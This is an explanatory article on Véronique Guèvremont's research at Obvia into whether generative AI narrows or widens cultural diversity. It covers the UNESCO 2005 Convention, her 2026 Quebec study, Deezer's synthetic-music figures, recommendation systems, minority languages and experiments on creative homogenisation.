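# Véronique Guèvremont's work at Obvia on artificial intelligence and the diversity of cultural expressions

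## Guèvremont, Obvia and the treaty behind the research

Véronique Guèvremont is a professor of law at Université Laval, in Quebec City. She specialises in the law of culture, which concerns what governments may do under international law to keep their own films, books and music in circulation. In recent years she has studied whether artificial intelligence narrows or widens the range of works, cultures and languages that people make and encounter, and what rules should be adopted in response. She does much of this research with Colette Brin, a Laval colleague who studies journalism. They work through Obvia, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology.

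Quebec's governments have spent decades trying to keep the mostly French-speaking province's culture visible on a mostly English-speaking continent. Before she taught law, Guèvremont worked for the province as head of European affairs at its delegation in Brussels from 1999 to 2002, according to her Université Laval staff profile, *Véronique Guèvremont*. From 2003 to 2005 she was an associate expert in UNESCO's Cultural Policies Division, while governments negotiated the treaty that her later work is based on. She completed a doctorate in Paris in 2009 and wrote a book on non-market values in the law of the World Trade Organization (2013). She also holds a UNESCO chair on the diversity of cultural expressions, a research and teaching programme that Laval has run under the UN agency's name since November 2016.

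Obvia dates from 2018, according to its *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The network has more than 250 researchers, according to its *Rethinking Culture in the Age of AI* (2025), and is supported by the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder. Its work is divided into hubs on subjects such as health, employment, education and law. Guèvremont and Brin jointly lead the hub on arts, media and cultural diversity. The events Obvia lists for the hub include lunchtime talks on UNESCO meetings and a study day on generative AI in animation.

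Guèvremont is also scientific co-director for innovations and societal implications at IVADO, a research consortium that Université de Montréal leads with four other institutions, including Laval. Obvia studies AI's effects on society, while IVADO, which has industry members, develops AI and promotes its adoption.

### The 2005 Convention

The treaty is the *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions*, which UNESCO's member states adopted in Paris on 20 October 2005. The "diversity of cultural expressions", a narrower subject than culture in general, is the variety of ways in which groups and societies express their cultures, including in films, music, books and other works.

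One objective in Article 1 of the Convention is to recognise the distinctive nature of cultural activities, goods and services as "vehicles of identity ...". The phrase is easiest to understand through trade law, Guèvremont's other field. Trade agreements generally restrict a state's freedom to favour home products over imports, so a quota for local films looks like protectionism if films are treated as ordinary products. Recognising that films also carry a people's identity gives the state a reason for the quota beyond sheltering an industry.

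Another objective is to reaffirm the sovereign right of states to maintain, adopt and implement the policies they "deem appropriate" to protect and promote the diversity of cultural expressions on their territory. This wording confirms a power but leaves its use to each government, so a state may choose to do little. A further objective is to increase international cooperation, above all to build the capacities of developing countries.

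Under the guiding principles in Article 2, cultural diversity can be protected only where human rights are secure, including people's ability to choose cultural expressions, and nobody may invoke the treaty to infringe those rights. A government could not, for instance, use it to justify censoring foreign books.

Guèvremont argues for applying a treaty from 2005 to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, music or video from patterns in existing material. In an interview for *Quel avenir pour la culture et les médias* (2024), an article from the university news service ULaval nouvelles, she said the Convention arose from a risk that globalisation would make works, styles and tastes more alike (cultural homogenisation). It also aimed to reduce the imbalance in cultural exchange between North and South, which persists. She argued that generative AI intensifies the old risk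 because its data come largely from a few rich Western countries, it reproduces content from existing material, and people will use it more and more. She sees "a certain urgency to act".

Guèvremont's argument depends on the inference from a model's training data to its output. A model trained mostly on English-language material could still, in principle, produce varied work if its users pushed it to. In the interview, she gave a reason to expect homogenisation but no measurements to show that it is happening.

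The comparison with globalisation is also imperfect. The worry in 2005 was largely that imported works would crowd out local ones in distribution, for which quotas and subsidies are a natural remedy. Generative AI affects how works are made as well. Guèvremont seems to accept this. She is one of the four members of a committee that advises Quebec's culture minister, and *La souveraineté culturelle du Québec à l'ère de l'IA* (Beaudoin, Duhaime and colleagues, 2026) describes how the committee's focus changed. In January 2024 it was chiefly concerned with discoverability, or how easily people find French-language works they were not looking for. By June 2026 the members were also asking which works train the models, and whether Quebec's creators should contribute theirs and on what terms. A right that states exercise "on their territory" is hard to apply to training, since a company can train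 its model elsewhere.

UNESCO has been looking for ways to adapt the 2005 Convention. Guèvremont was one of 18 experts in a reflection group that began its work in Quebec in May 2024 and finished that December. The group's proposals included an additional protocol to the Convention. She had seen how long it takes to negotiate such a text. Beaudoin and colleagues recall that the Convention's negotiators needed three meetings, totalling five weeks, to agree on a final version.

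### The book and the dialogues

The hub's first large publication was *Intelligence artificielle, culture et médias* (Guèvremont and Brin, 2024), a collection of essays with 21 chapters by 39 authors from Quebec and elsewhere, many of them early in their careers. Presses de l'Université Laval published it under a licence that lets anyone read and share it for free. Guèvremont and Brin edited the volume and wrote the introduction, but Guèvremont has no chapter of her own in it. Iris Richer, a doctoral student at Laval, coordinated it, and René Audet, Sofian Audry, Alain Kiyindou, Octavio Kulesz and Sylvain Parasie made up the scientific committee.

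The book has four parts:

- Artistic creation (five chapters). François Levin, a philosopher, asks what it would take for a machine to produce something new. Others deal with theatre, board games and video games.
- Recommendation and distribution (six chapters), on the software that chooses and ranks what a platform shows each user. Lily-Cannelle Mathieu interviewed young adults in Quebec about what helps or hinders them in steering it. Ève Givois and four colleagues tried out automated recommendations on Tënk, a cooperative platform for documentary film.
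- Heritage (three chapters), on languages and cultural practices in Senegal, the transcription of handwritten archaeological archives, and the work of tour guides.
- Intellectual property, human rights and cultural diversity (seven chapters). Alexandra Bensamoun, a professor of law at Université Paris-Saclay, insists that a work remains under copyright even when an AI developer treats it as data.

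The chapter closest to Guèvremont's own concerns is by Richer and Clémence Varin, both doctoral students and members of her UNESCO chair. They examined whether existing instruments for governing AI include cultural concerns, and argue for "culturally responsible" AI. Varin had spent two years at the Convention's secretariat in Paris.

Guèvremont and Brin write that several chapters show some confidence that AI can help creators, while most authors mainly share worries or questions. They give no count and don't separate the worries from the questions. Going by the editors' summaries, the three heritage chapters lean towards AI's uses, as does Viêt Cao and Juliette Denis's case for cultural organisations pooling their data. At least three chapters lean clearly the other way. Lucia Flores Echaiz treats recommendation algorithms as a threat to human rights, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs and Céline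 Castets-Renard examine the sexist stereotypes that female-voiced assistants encourage, and Thibault Grison and Virginie Julliard study automated moderation that hides LGBT content. Much of the rest is exploratory. The editors call the field embryonic and present the book partly as a reflection of the intuitions of its time.

The heritage chapters pleasantly surprised Guèvremont. She told ULaval nouvelles that researchers in that area had written about benefits as well as what minority cultures could lose.

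Two weeks before the book's launch in June 2024, Obvia and IVADO held a public panel in Quebec City. A written version followed in May 2025 as the dialogues on rethinking culture. Guèvremont shared the scientific direction with David Hartell of IVADO, Charlotte Tessier and Félix-Arnaud Morin-Bertrand, and wrote the introduction. Kulesz, a publisher and UNESCO expert, gave the opening reflection, and Brian Myles, director of the newspaper *Le Devoir*, moderated. The panellists were Brin and Bensamoun, the film-maker Jeremy Peter Allen, the artist and composer Adam Basanta, Yves Jacquier of the games company Ubisoft, and Véronique Rankin, who runs the cultural organisation Wapikoni mobile. Guèvremont reported that the panellists were generally optimistic that human creators would keep finding ways to distinguish themselves from machines.

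In October 2025, artists, researchers, First Nations representatives and public officials met at a symposium for the Convention's twentieth anniversary. The symposium produced the 28 priority actions in Obvia's *Agir maintenant pour renforcer notre souveraineté culturelle*.

### The 2026 study

The most substantial piece of research in the series is *Enjeux de l'intelligence artificielle pour les milieux de la culture*, a report published in May 2026 and jointly signed by Guèvremont and Brin (2026). It examines how AI is affecting culture and the news media in Quebec. Jules Poulain-Welter was the main research assistant for culture, with Laura O'Brien, Zoé Lotenberg, Nathan Marseille, Marie-Hélène Oulimata Mbaye and Tessier. Yonn Calvez was the main research assistant for the media, with Johanne Chanca. Catherine Lespérance also collaborated on the project.

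Obvia carried out the study under a mandate that specified which sectors to cover. The mandate apparently came from Quebec's Ministry of Culture and Communications, and the study thanks two ministry officials for their contribution. The ministry, Obvia and the Fonds de recherche du Québec funded the work.

The work began with a review of academic research and of "grey" literature such as reports and white papers. The team gave priority to documents from Quebec and added a few from other jurisdictions and international bodies. Preparatory interviews with academic specialists followed in the winter of 2025, and interviews with people working in culture and the media in the spring. The team then updated the review in the summer and started writing in the autumn. (The authors date the first review to the summer and autumn of 2025, but since they also place it before the interviews, they probably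 mean 2024.)

In all they spoke to 57 people:

| Field | Practitioners | Academics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiovisual | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Publishing | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Music | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Visual and performing arts | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Across cultural sectors | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **All culture** | **29** | **4** | **33** |
| **News media** | **18** | **6** | **24** |
| **Total** | **47** | **10** | **57** |

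The "practitioners" from the cultural sector included artists, other professionals and representatives of civil society. Some of these representatives were members of the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, which campaigns on the questions the study examines and regularly works with Guèvremont. The practitioners from the media sector were managers, spokespeople for unions and associations, and working experts. Almost all the practitioners were from Quebec.

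A design like this is good at bringing out what people in a sector notice and fear, and why, but it cannot show how common a view is. Guèvremont and Brin report that everyone they interviewed in music, a group of eight people, thought AI had considerably affected the Quebec industry. They also write that in everyone's opinion generative AI invents nothing, but they cite only three interviewees and one publication for this. The interviewees were also describing the tools of early 2025, more than a year before the report came out.

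Readers can check where a claim comes from. Interviewees are anonymous, but each has a code made up of a sector and a number, and these codes appear alongside the references to published work. The authors cite two interviewees and a 2021 European Parliament document for the claim that training data favour the most visible cultures, notably Anglo-American ones. It is harder to tell testimony from the authors' own judgement, because they often move from one to the other within a paragraph, and then to what governments ought to do.

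The study's advice is addressed partly to the ministry that helped pay for it. Guèvremont also sits on the minister's advisory committee, whose other members are Louise Beaudoin, a former Quebec minister of culture, Clément Duhaime, a former administrator of the international organisation of French-speaking countries, and Patrick Taillon, a constitutional lawyer at Laval. In its report of 17 June 2026, the committee cited the May study for the warning that generative AI could push the traditional players in culture to the margins.

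## How AI could narrow the range of works and languages

Guèvremont and Brin argue that AI narrows culture through a cycle that begins with the data a model learns from, continues with whether listeners find a work, and then returns to the data. Each step makes the next one worse. Their 2026 study discusses the steps separately, mostly by industry, but the argument is stronger when they are presented in order.

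### From training data to finished works

Guèvremont and Brin argue that AI tools tend to produce commercial work with an American or European look because their training data favour English-language and Western material. They cite a 2024 publication by Octavio Kulesz and one interviewee from the audiovisual sector. A section they also led in Obvia's 2025 overview of AI's effects on society makes the same point, relying on a report from France's national film centre. Neither text gives a percentage. The direction of the skew is hardly in doubt, but outsiders can't measure its size because the developers of the big commercial models keep their training data secret.

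A generative system narrows the range of music if it produces common forms even more often than they appear in its training data. In an invented example, nine songs in ten in the data follow a common form and one in ten a rare one. A model that copied those proportions would write the rare form a tenth of the time, which would leave the range as it was. If the model squared the odds, nine to one would become 81 to one, and the rare form would turn up only once in 82 songs. Generative systems do often favour what is already common, partly because developers tune them to produce what most users will like. One of the study's music interviewees had noticed that song generators were fairly good at very popular music and much worse at anything atypical.

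Creators who use the tools can then end up making similar work. Someone who asks a model for a storyboard or a chord sequence starts from the likely version and has to work to depart from it. Guèvremont and Brin cite research in which people without artistic training soon got similar results from image generators, while trained artists got further. Artists now also use AI to write grant applications, and two people Guèvremont and Brin interviewed said this could make the applications uniform.

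All six people the team met in the audiovisual sector thought that large AI models reproduce dominant styles. One of them feared for the identity of Quebec cinema and described a loop in which those styles become norms and then reproduce themselves. This loop can only happen, though, if audiences see works in the dominant styles more often than other works.

### How recommendation can favour the familiar

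Guèvremont and Brin take their account of Spotify's recommendations from a 2024 study for Sacem and GEMA, the French and German societies that collect royalties for songwriters. The study lists three methods.

Collaborative filtering compares users' playlists and needs no information about the music itself. If thousands of people who like one singer also add a second singer to their playlists, the software recommends the second singer to other fans of the first. Hits share playlists with many other songs, which gives the software many opportunities to recommend them. But when nobody has added a song to a playlist, the software has no data on which to base a recommendation, so the song stays off playlists.

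Another method analyses text, both a song's metadata (its title, genre and credits) and what the media write about it. This software has far more text to analyse for an artist with hundreds of English-language reviews than for a singer in Innu-aimun, an Indigenous language of Quebec and Labrador, who may have little more than a page on a local radio station's site.

Audio modelling uses a neural network to find recordings with a similar structure and rhythm. It is the most promising of the three methods for newcomers, because it can analyse a song that has no listeners or press coverage. It narrows taste in a different way, by recommending music similar to what the listener already plays. It is also likely to recommend synthetic tracks that imitate a popular style.

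Spotify could offset all of these tendencies, for instance by reserving places for unfamiliar songs, but outsiders can't see how much it does so. Guèvremont and Brin think commercial incentives discourage this. A February 2025 panel where Guèvremont spoke discussed research showing that platforms increasingly suggest content they have financed or produced, according to Université Laval's *L’influence de l’intelligence artificielle sur la culture francophone* (2025). The panel also heard that many users now look for a mood instead of an artist. A music interviewee in the 2026 study said that a platform would pay no royalties if it filled its mood playlists with its own AI music, though Spotify does not acknowledge making any.

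Obvia's *L’IA face à la diversité linguistique et culturelle* (2026), a January briefing note for public officials, puts French-speaking Quebec artists at 4.6% of the most-played streaming tracks in the province in 2024. Their share of physical sales was four times higher, or about 18%. The gap is consistent with recommendation software hurting local music, but people who buy CDs probably differ in age and taste from people who stream, so the comparison can't isolate the software's effect. The note also shows that foreign-owned platforms account for at least 98% of the streaming time of Quebecers aged 12 to 24. This figure measures who owns the platforms, so time spent watching a Quebec series on Netflix would count as foreign.

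### Deezer's figures

Guèvremont and Brin fear that synthetic songs, which cost very little to make, will push human-made songs out of view. Their main evidence comes from Deezer, a French streaming service that began detecting fully AI-generated tracks in early 2025. They report that Deezer received more than 20,000 such tracks a day in April 2025, nearly 18% of uploads, and 75,000 a day in 2026, which they put at 50%.

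The 50% figure was premature. Deezer (2026) put the April share of fully synthetic uploads at 44%, and the newspaper story that Guèvremont and Brin cite has "nearly half" in its headline. The difference affects whether human output appears to have fallen. In April 2025, 20,000 fully synthetic uploads a day made up 18% of the total, which implies about 111,000 uploads, of which 91,000 were not fully synthetic. If the 75,000 fully synthetic uploads a day in April 2026 were 50% of the total, only 75,000 others would remain, a fall of more than a sixth in a year. With the correct 44%, the total is about 170,000 and the remainder 95,000, so there was no fall.

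The table extends the calculation. The 2025 counts up to September come from The Fader's *AI-generated songs are flooding Deezer* (2025), and the first two shares come from Guèvremont and Brin's study. The later figures come from company releases in November (Deezer, 2025) and in January and April (Deezer, 2026).

| Month | Fully AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Implied total | Implied remainder |
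|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 111,000 | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 107,000 | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 147,000 | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 154,000 | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 170,000 | 95,000 |

Deezer rounds its numbers ("over 60,000", "nearly 75,000"), so the last two columns could be off by about 10,000. Rounding may explain the September dip, since a true count of 34,000 AI uploads would raise the remainder to 87,000. Still, daily AI uploads grew by about 65,000 over the whole period and total daily uploads by about 70,000, so nearly all the growth came from AI. The remainder isn't purely human either. Deezer's chief executive told Reuters that tracks made with some AI assistance are harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music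 Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026).

*Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that the share passed half in July 2026. By October the count was close to 90,000 a day, according to 송 (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree.

In April 2026, synthetic tracks made up 44% of uploads to Deezer but drew between 1% and 3% of streams, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* reports that Deezer flagged as many as 85% of those streams as fraudulent, mostly because bots played the tracks to collect royalties, and refused to pay for them. (Guèvremont and Brin write that Deezer excludes the tracks themselves from payment, which is a broader policy.) If the true proportion is 85%, genuine plays of synthetic music make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all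 streams.

Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which must help explain why almost nobody seems to hear them despite their number. On Spotify, AI-generated bands have drawn millions of streams without telling listeners how they made the music, according to The Star. Even on Deezer, the tracks still reach people's playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data show that 57% of people do. The two percentages may describe different groups of people, and one track is presumably enough to count. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it licenses its detection software to other companies.

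In a lecture on 31 March 2026, summarised by Université Laval, Guèvremont said that about 50,000 synthetic tracks go online each day and make up 35% of the music added to platforms such as Spotify and Deezer. These are roughly the figures Deezer reported in November 2025 for its own platform, which she extended to others, and Deezer had already reported a higher count by the time she spoke. She also cited a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which found that 97% of listeners can't tell synthetic music from human music. This finding helps her case more than the upload counts do, because listeners who would rather hear people can't act on that preference if a platform doesn't label synthetic music.

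Guèvremont and Brin's 2026 study also needs correcting where it says that Spotify removed more than 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2024. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed over 75 million "spammy" tracks in the previous twelve months. Spam includes duplicates and mass uploads, whether or not AI made them, so the number of AI-generated tracks among the 75 million is unknown.

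Crowding may do more harm in book publishing, where somebody has to look at each submission. In her lecture, Guèvremont cited the legal director of Quebec's publishers' association, who said that the publisher Québec Amérique used to receive about 3,000 manuscripts a year and received 10,000 in 2025, many of them AI-generated. With the same staff, the publisher can spend less than a third as much time reading each manuscript. A first novel in an unusual style probably suffers most from a hurried reading.

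### When models learn from models

Synthetic works can also become training data for later models. In the earlier example, the first model produced the rare form once in 82 songs. If a second model had the same bias and learned only from those songs, the odds against the rare form would rise from 81 to one to 6,561 to one. But if human songs in the original proportions made up half of the training data for the second model and every later one, the rare form would level off at about three songs in a thousand, compared with one in ten originally.

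Guèvremont and Brin rely here on the French economist Joëlle Farchy, who argues that models trained on synthetic data become repetitive and need a constant supply of new and varied human work. They add that models collapse without it, and cite a 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026. That year is nearly over, and models have kept improving. Developers can filter out synthetic material, as Deezer's software suggests for music, or select the best of it. Collapse therefore looks unlikely, but a slow loss of rare styles is more plausible. A model can improve greatly at reasoning or coding while its range of musical or literary styles shrinks, and the usual benchmarks would not show the loss.

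### Pay, first jobs and the number of people who create

If models need new human work, it matters whether people can still afford to make it. In her lecture, Guèvremont said that AI penalises artists twice, because developers train models on artists' work without permission or payment, and the models' output then competes with them.

Obvia's 2025 overview says that AI may be costing music creators up to 27% of their income and audiovisual creators up to 21%. These figures, which it took from other publications, originate in forecasts of revenue at risk by 2028 that creators' royalty societies commissioned. They are not measured losses. The same chapter lists AI's effect on jobs and incomes among its open research questions.

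The interviews better explain how lower pay could reduce variety. One interviewee said that many actors earn an essential part of their income from dubbing. An actor who pays the rent by dubbing American series can afford to take a low-paid part in a small play. If software does the dubbing, the play may lose its actor, and nobody would trace the loss to AI. AI also lets actors dub themselves into several languages, which makes a film cheaper to export. But Guèvremont and Brin find that so far only big productions and established actors seem to benefit.

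An interviewee from publishing described translators as demoted to revising a machine's work. According to the January briefing note, experts at an Obvia event in December 2025 all agreed that translation still needs people, but they expected translators' work to become editing and quality control.

Entry-level work is also vulnerable. Beginners in the arts often learn by doing simple jobs such as assisting, preparing material or running a box office, and AI can take over much of this work. One interviewee described an "elitism of skills", in which employers advertise only for highly qualified people. The same person said that AI lets juniors with almost no experience do more complex work quickly. Beginners who find jobs may therefore progress faster, even if fewer are hired.

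Another interviewee expected the public to react to dubious content by turning to human artists they already trust. Guèvremont and Brin point out that this would protect established artists and make it harder for unknown ones to win a following. They also expect artists from minorities to be hurt more, since a market that rewards dominant styles leaves less for them.

All this is plausible, but little data supports it. Several interviewees asked for a thorough study of AI and cultural employment in Quebec, and Guèvremont and Brin agree it is needed. Cheaper tools might also bring new people into the arts, and the interviews can't show which effect is larger.

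### Quebec French, Indigenous languages and translation

Low-resource languages have little digital material from which AI can learn. According to Obvia's briefing note, large language models struggle with local expressions, humour and sarcasm when they don't have enough of this material. French as a whole has plenty, but Quebec French has much less, and systems designed for Parisian French often misunderstand it. The note gives the example of a phone that corrects *je suis tanné* ("I'm fed up") to *talentueux* ("talented").

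Part of the problem is how a model splits text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. The splits depend on which strings are common in the training data. A frequent word usually stays whole, but a Quebec expression may break into fragments that carry little meaning by themselves, and the data contains too few examples for the model to learn what they mean together.

Better AI translation could put far more French on Quebec's screens without adding works created in French. At the February 2025 panel, Guèvremont argued against simply requiring platforms to carry a percentage of content in French, because they could use AI to fill the quota with automatically subtitled American works. She wanted a law that favours works originally created in French, on the ground that a language carries a culture. Her distinction is useful because a catalogue could offer more languages while its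 stories come from a less diverse range of places. In December 2025, Quebec's National Assembly adopted Bill 109, which creates a right to discover and have access to cultural content originally in French.

Machine translation can also lose meaning that English doesn't express, because systems often translate between two small languages through English. French and Spanish, for example, both distinguish between a familiar and a polite "you", but a system that translates between them through English has to guess which one to use. At the same panel, Richard Khoury, a computer scientist at Laval, defended using English this way on practical grounds. Direct translation among the world's 6,000 or so languages would take about 36 million systems, one for each ordered pair. Going through English would take roughly 12,000, two for each other language. These totals apply only if each pair needs its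 own system. A single multilingual model can now handle many pairs, though it still needs data for each language. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at Université de Montréal, suggested using several major languages as intermediaries, with French, for instance, linking the local languages of French-speaking Africa.

In a small test in January 2026, Obvia's staff asked ChatGPT to translate "the doctor and the nurse treat the patient" into French, and it made the doctor masculine and the nurse feminine. One sentence can't show how often this happens, and according to the note, ChatGPT also offered gender-neutral versions for "housekeeper".

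Indigenous languages are worse off than French. According to the note, they carry complex knowledge tied to particular contexts, and translating them into European languages causes a net loss of meaning. Bill 109 does not mention them, although they are native to Quebec, unlike French. Guèvremont and Brin add that poor internet access keeps many rural and Indigenous people from taking part in cultural life online, and that practices that depend on oral tradition are gradually disappearing.

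Collecting more data may work for some languages. Iceland has about 400,000 people, and its government and companies have worked with OpenAI to train models in Icelandic, starting with GPT-4. The briefing note lists the benefits that Iceland expects, such as digital services in Icelandic and live translation of videos and games for children, but no results. It also cites an article headlined with a former prime minister's warning that AI and English-language media could kill Icelandic.

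Iceland also has a state that can decide to hand over its texts. The decision is harder for an Indigenous community, because a model can learn its language only from material that speakers may not want to release. Guèvremont and Brin cite research according to which dignity includes the right to decide which cultural forms may circulate. Obvia's note accordingly supports using AI to revive languages, provided that the communities run the projects. Some communities may prefer to keep their languages out of the models, even if AI tools then continue to work poorly for them.

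## How AI could widen creation, and what the evidence shows

The people Guèvremont and Brin interviewed disagreed about whether AI makes works less varied. Some expected it to bring more people into the arts and let artists try things they could never have afforded, largely because it would lower costs.

### Cheaper production and new kinds of work

The clearest example is film, where a scene with a large crowd or an elaborate set used to need one of Montreal's big studios. Two interviewees said that AI can now generate crowds, sets and locations, so film-makers elsewhere in Quebec can shoot such scenes for much less. AI also helps with storyboards, lighting, colour and sound. These uses matter because the sector is made up largely of independents and small companies. If more films come from outside Montreal, the range of places and stories on screen could grow, even if the generated crowds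 look alike.

In music, artists and producers use AI most in recording, editing, mixing and mastering (the final adjustment of a recording's sound). One interviewee said that cheaper self-production helps musicians with little money stay competitive. People in several sectors also use AI for routine writing, such as summaries, to free time for their own projects. One of them wanted companies to put the savings into new work, since they could just as easily cut creative jobs instead.

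Some artists use AI to make new kinds of work. At concerts by the British musician Imogen Heap, a tool called Mogen analyses biometric and atmospheric data from the crowd and alters the music, lighting or visuals in response. Theatre companies have tried AI as a stage partner. In Quebec, an interviewee described Insuula, a music project co-created with an AI, as proof that AI can prompt ideas without replacing the musician. Visual artists accept AI fairly readily in their own field, even in a central role, but object when publishers or festivals use it for book covers and posters.

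AI can also help people find local works. A cooperative of independent bookshops in Quebec compiled detailed data about books and used it to build TAMIS, a "reading robot" that recommends titles to suit a reader's tastes and that booksellers use to advise customers. Guèvremont and Brin give no sales figures, though one interviewee thought TAMIS could help sell Quebec books. Streaming platforms also match works to tastes, but local bookshops own TAMIS and have different reasons for recommending one title over another, so recommendation software need not favour foreign hits.

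The best tools are expensive. Guèvremont and Brin put the top version of ChatGPT at about US$200 a month and the largest plan for Midjourney, an image generator, at US$120. Together they cost about US$3,840 a year, which is a lot for a small theatre company. Training is also scarce, and one interviewee complained of having to make an "AI transition" when the digital transition had barely finished.

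### The view from different trades

The panellists in Obvia's May 2024 dialogues based their arguments mostly on their own work. Octavio Kulesz, a publisher, expected the number of books available to readers to grow from several million to billions. He thought AI would lower the barriers to creating and let cultural companies do much more with fewer resources. He also feared that the digital divide between rich and poor countries would become a creative divide, which would be harder to close.

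Yves Jacquier of Ubisoft gave the best reason for optimism. He said AI tends to smooth out differences, so creators should use it to make something that stands out. He pointed to recent American hits that had gone back to a voice and a guitar. He also recalled that musicians once had to rent a studio to record an album. Now anyone can do it at home, and he saw no fewer musicians and much more variety. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a song generator, unlike a home studio, suggests melodies. Jacquier thought the main problem was finding the good work among some 100,000 new tracks a day on Spotify.

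The artist and composer Adam Basanta doubted that AI was changing art much. In his view, an image becomes art through people's dialogue with it, however it was made. He added that most pop songs already come from groups of 40 or 50 people, usually the same ones, who reduce a large body of music to a few measurable effects. If he is right, the human work that critics want to protect is less varied than they think.

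The film-maker Jeremy Peter Allen liked being able to try many versions of an image quickly, but found that the tools' unprompted output was geared to the average viewer. In his screenwriting class, he gave ChatGPT the term's assignment, a 15-page script. It stopped mid-scene after five pages, and the students laughed at the result. When Obvia published the dialogues a year later, Guèvremont opened them with the example of Hervé Le Tellier, a Goncourt prize-winning novelist who had written a very short story in competition with ChatGPT and called its version "mind-blowing". Objections to the quality of AI's work become outdated quickly. Neither test measured variety, which would require comparing a hundred stories from ChatGPT with a hundred by different novelists.

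Véronique Rankin, of Wapikoni mobile, saw less to gain from AI. People learn Indigenous crafts from one another, often by watching their mothers, and the designs and colours differ between nations and even between communities. She thought AI was too general to capture such detail. She still wanted elders to learn about it, because they hold the knowledge that others might want to share through it.

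### What happened when artists adopted image generators

Cheaper tools make culture more diverse only if people use them to make different things. Zhou and Lee, in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), tested this on more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing website, including about 5,800 known adopters of AI. They compared changes in adopters' work after they began using image generators with changes in other artists' work over the same period. To measure novelty, they converted each picture into numbers and calculated its distance from other pictures in subject matter and, separately, in visual style.

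| Measure | Change among adopters, relative to other artists |
|---|---|
| Works posted | Up 25%, after a larger early jump |
| Favourites per view | Up by half, from 2% to 3% by the sixth month |
| Average novelty of subject | Down |
| Highest novelty of subject | Up, though only marginally significant |
| Average novelty of style | Down |
| Highest novelty of style | Down |

The pictures became more alike, but viewers liked them more. The most original subjects became even more original, which supports the optimists. But even the most original styles became less so, much as Guèvremont and Brin's interviewees feared when they spoke of dominant aesthetics. Zhou and Lee also found that favourites were spread more evenly among artists who adopted AI than among other artists, so the gains did not all go to a few stars.

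Guèvremont and Brin cite Zhou and Lee's paper and a 2025 article by Hall and Schofield for the claim that trained artists get more varied results from image generators than untrained people do. Zhou and Lee grouped artists by the originality of their earlier work, not by training. They found that artists who explored newer ideas with AI tended to earn more favourites whatever their starting point, though this part of their evidence is a correlation. The comparison between trained and untrained people may come from Hall and Schofield's article. Guèvremont and Brin's summary also omits the fall in average novelty, which is the best support for their own argument in Zhou and Lee's paper.

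Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed 31,076 creators from August 2021 to December 2023 and looked only at subject matter. Their method resembles plotting every picture on a map of ideas and stretching a rubber band around the points, so that the pictures furthest from everything else touch the band. Midjourney's release in early 2022 had no immediate effect on the creative frontier of artists who used AI. That frontier began to grow faster after October 2022, when Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released as an open-source model that users could adapt to niche subjects.

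After Midjourney's release, AI users contributed on average 2.2% more of these frontier pictures than comparable artists. The gain came from making more pictures overall, and at equal output they would have contributed 2.1% fewer. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that working with AI made any single picture more likely to be new, but it did spread the discoveries more evenly among creators. The top tenth of AI-using creators made nearly 35% of their group's frontier pictures before the tools appeared and about 23% by the end of 2023. Among artists who did not use AI, the top tenth's share stayed above 30%.

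Both sides can cite these results. Suppose an artist who made ten pictures a month, two of them novel, now makes twenty, three of them novel. The artist produces more novel pictures, but their share of the work falls from 20% to 15%. Whether the public sees more variety then depends on how well a platform picks out the novel work. The rubber band also can't show whether pictures are crowding together in the middle, and it ignores style, where Zhou and Lee found the clearest losses. The website mainly serves hobbyists, so professionals may behave differently.

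### Experiments with writers

Experiments can isolate the effect of AI better than website data. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises several from 2024. Doshi and Hauser found that readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but that the stories were more similar to one another. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that ideas people developed with ChatGPT were also more similar to one another. Moon, Green and Kushlev compared human essays with GPT-4 essays and found that the human essays added about two to eight times as much to the variety of the collection.

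A writer can therefore gain from AI while literature as a whole loses variety, and the writer would have no way of noticing. Ratings of single works can't detect the loss either. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, 255 people rated images for creativity. They rated visual artists' images highest and images made by AI with little human guidance lowest. With more guidance, the AI's images scored close to those of people who weren't artists. These ratings are evidence about quality, and a generator that outscored every artist could still narrow art if it kept producing similar images.

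Switching between models may not help much. According to *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all now old models, each repeated themselves and also gave answers similar to one another's. Tuning models to please users may be one cause.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports the most useful recent experiment for Guèvremont's question, because it tested something like Jacquier's argument that creators have a reason to be different. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use an AI assistant freely. Separately, half were offered bonuses for originality and half for technical quality.

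The AI's full drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with some version of "I woke up". People recovered much of the lost variety by editing the drafts and asking for changes, but on most measures their finished texts were still more alike than those of people who wrote alone. AI users who could earn rewards for originality copied less of the AI's text and wrote more varied pitches, though the technical quality was slightly lower. The effect on stories was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. In both trials, AI users' texts remained less varied than those of people writing alone, even with the rewards.

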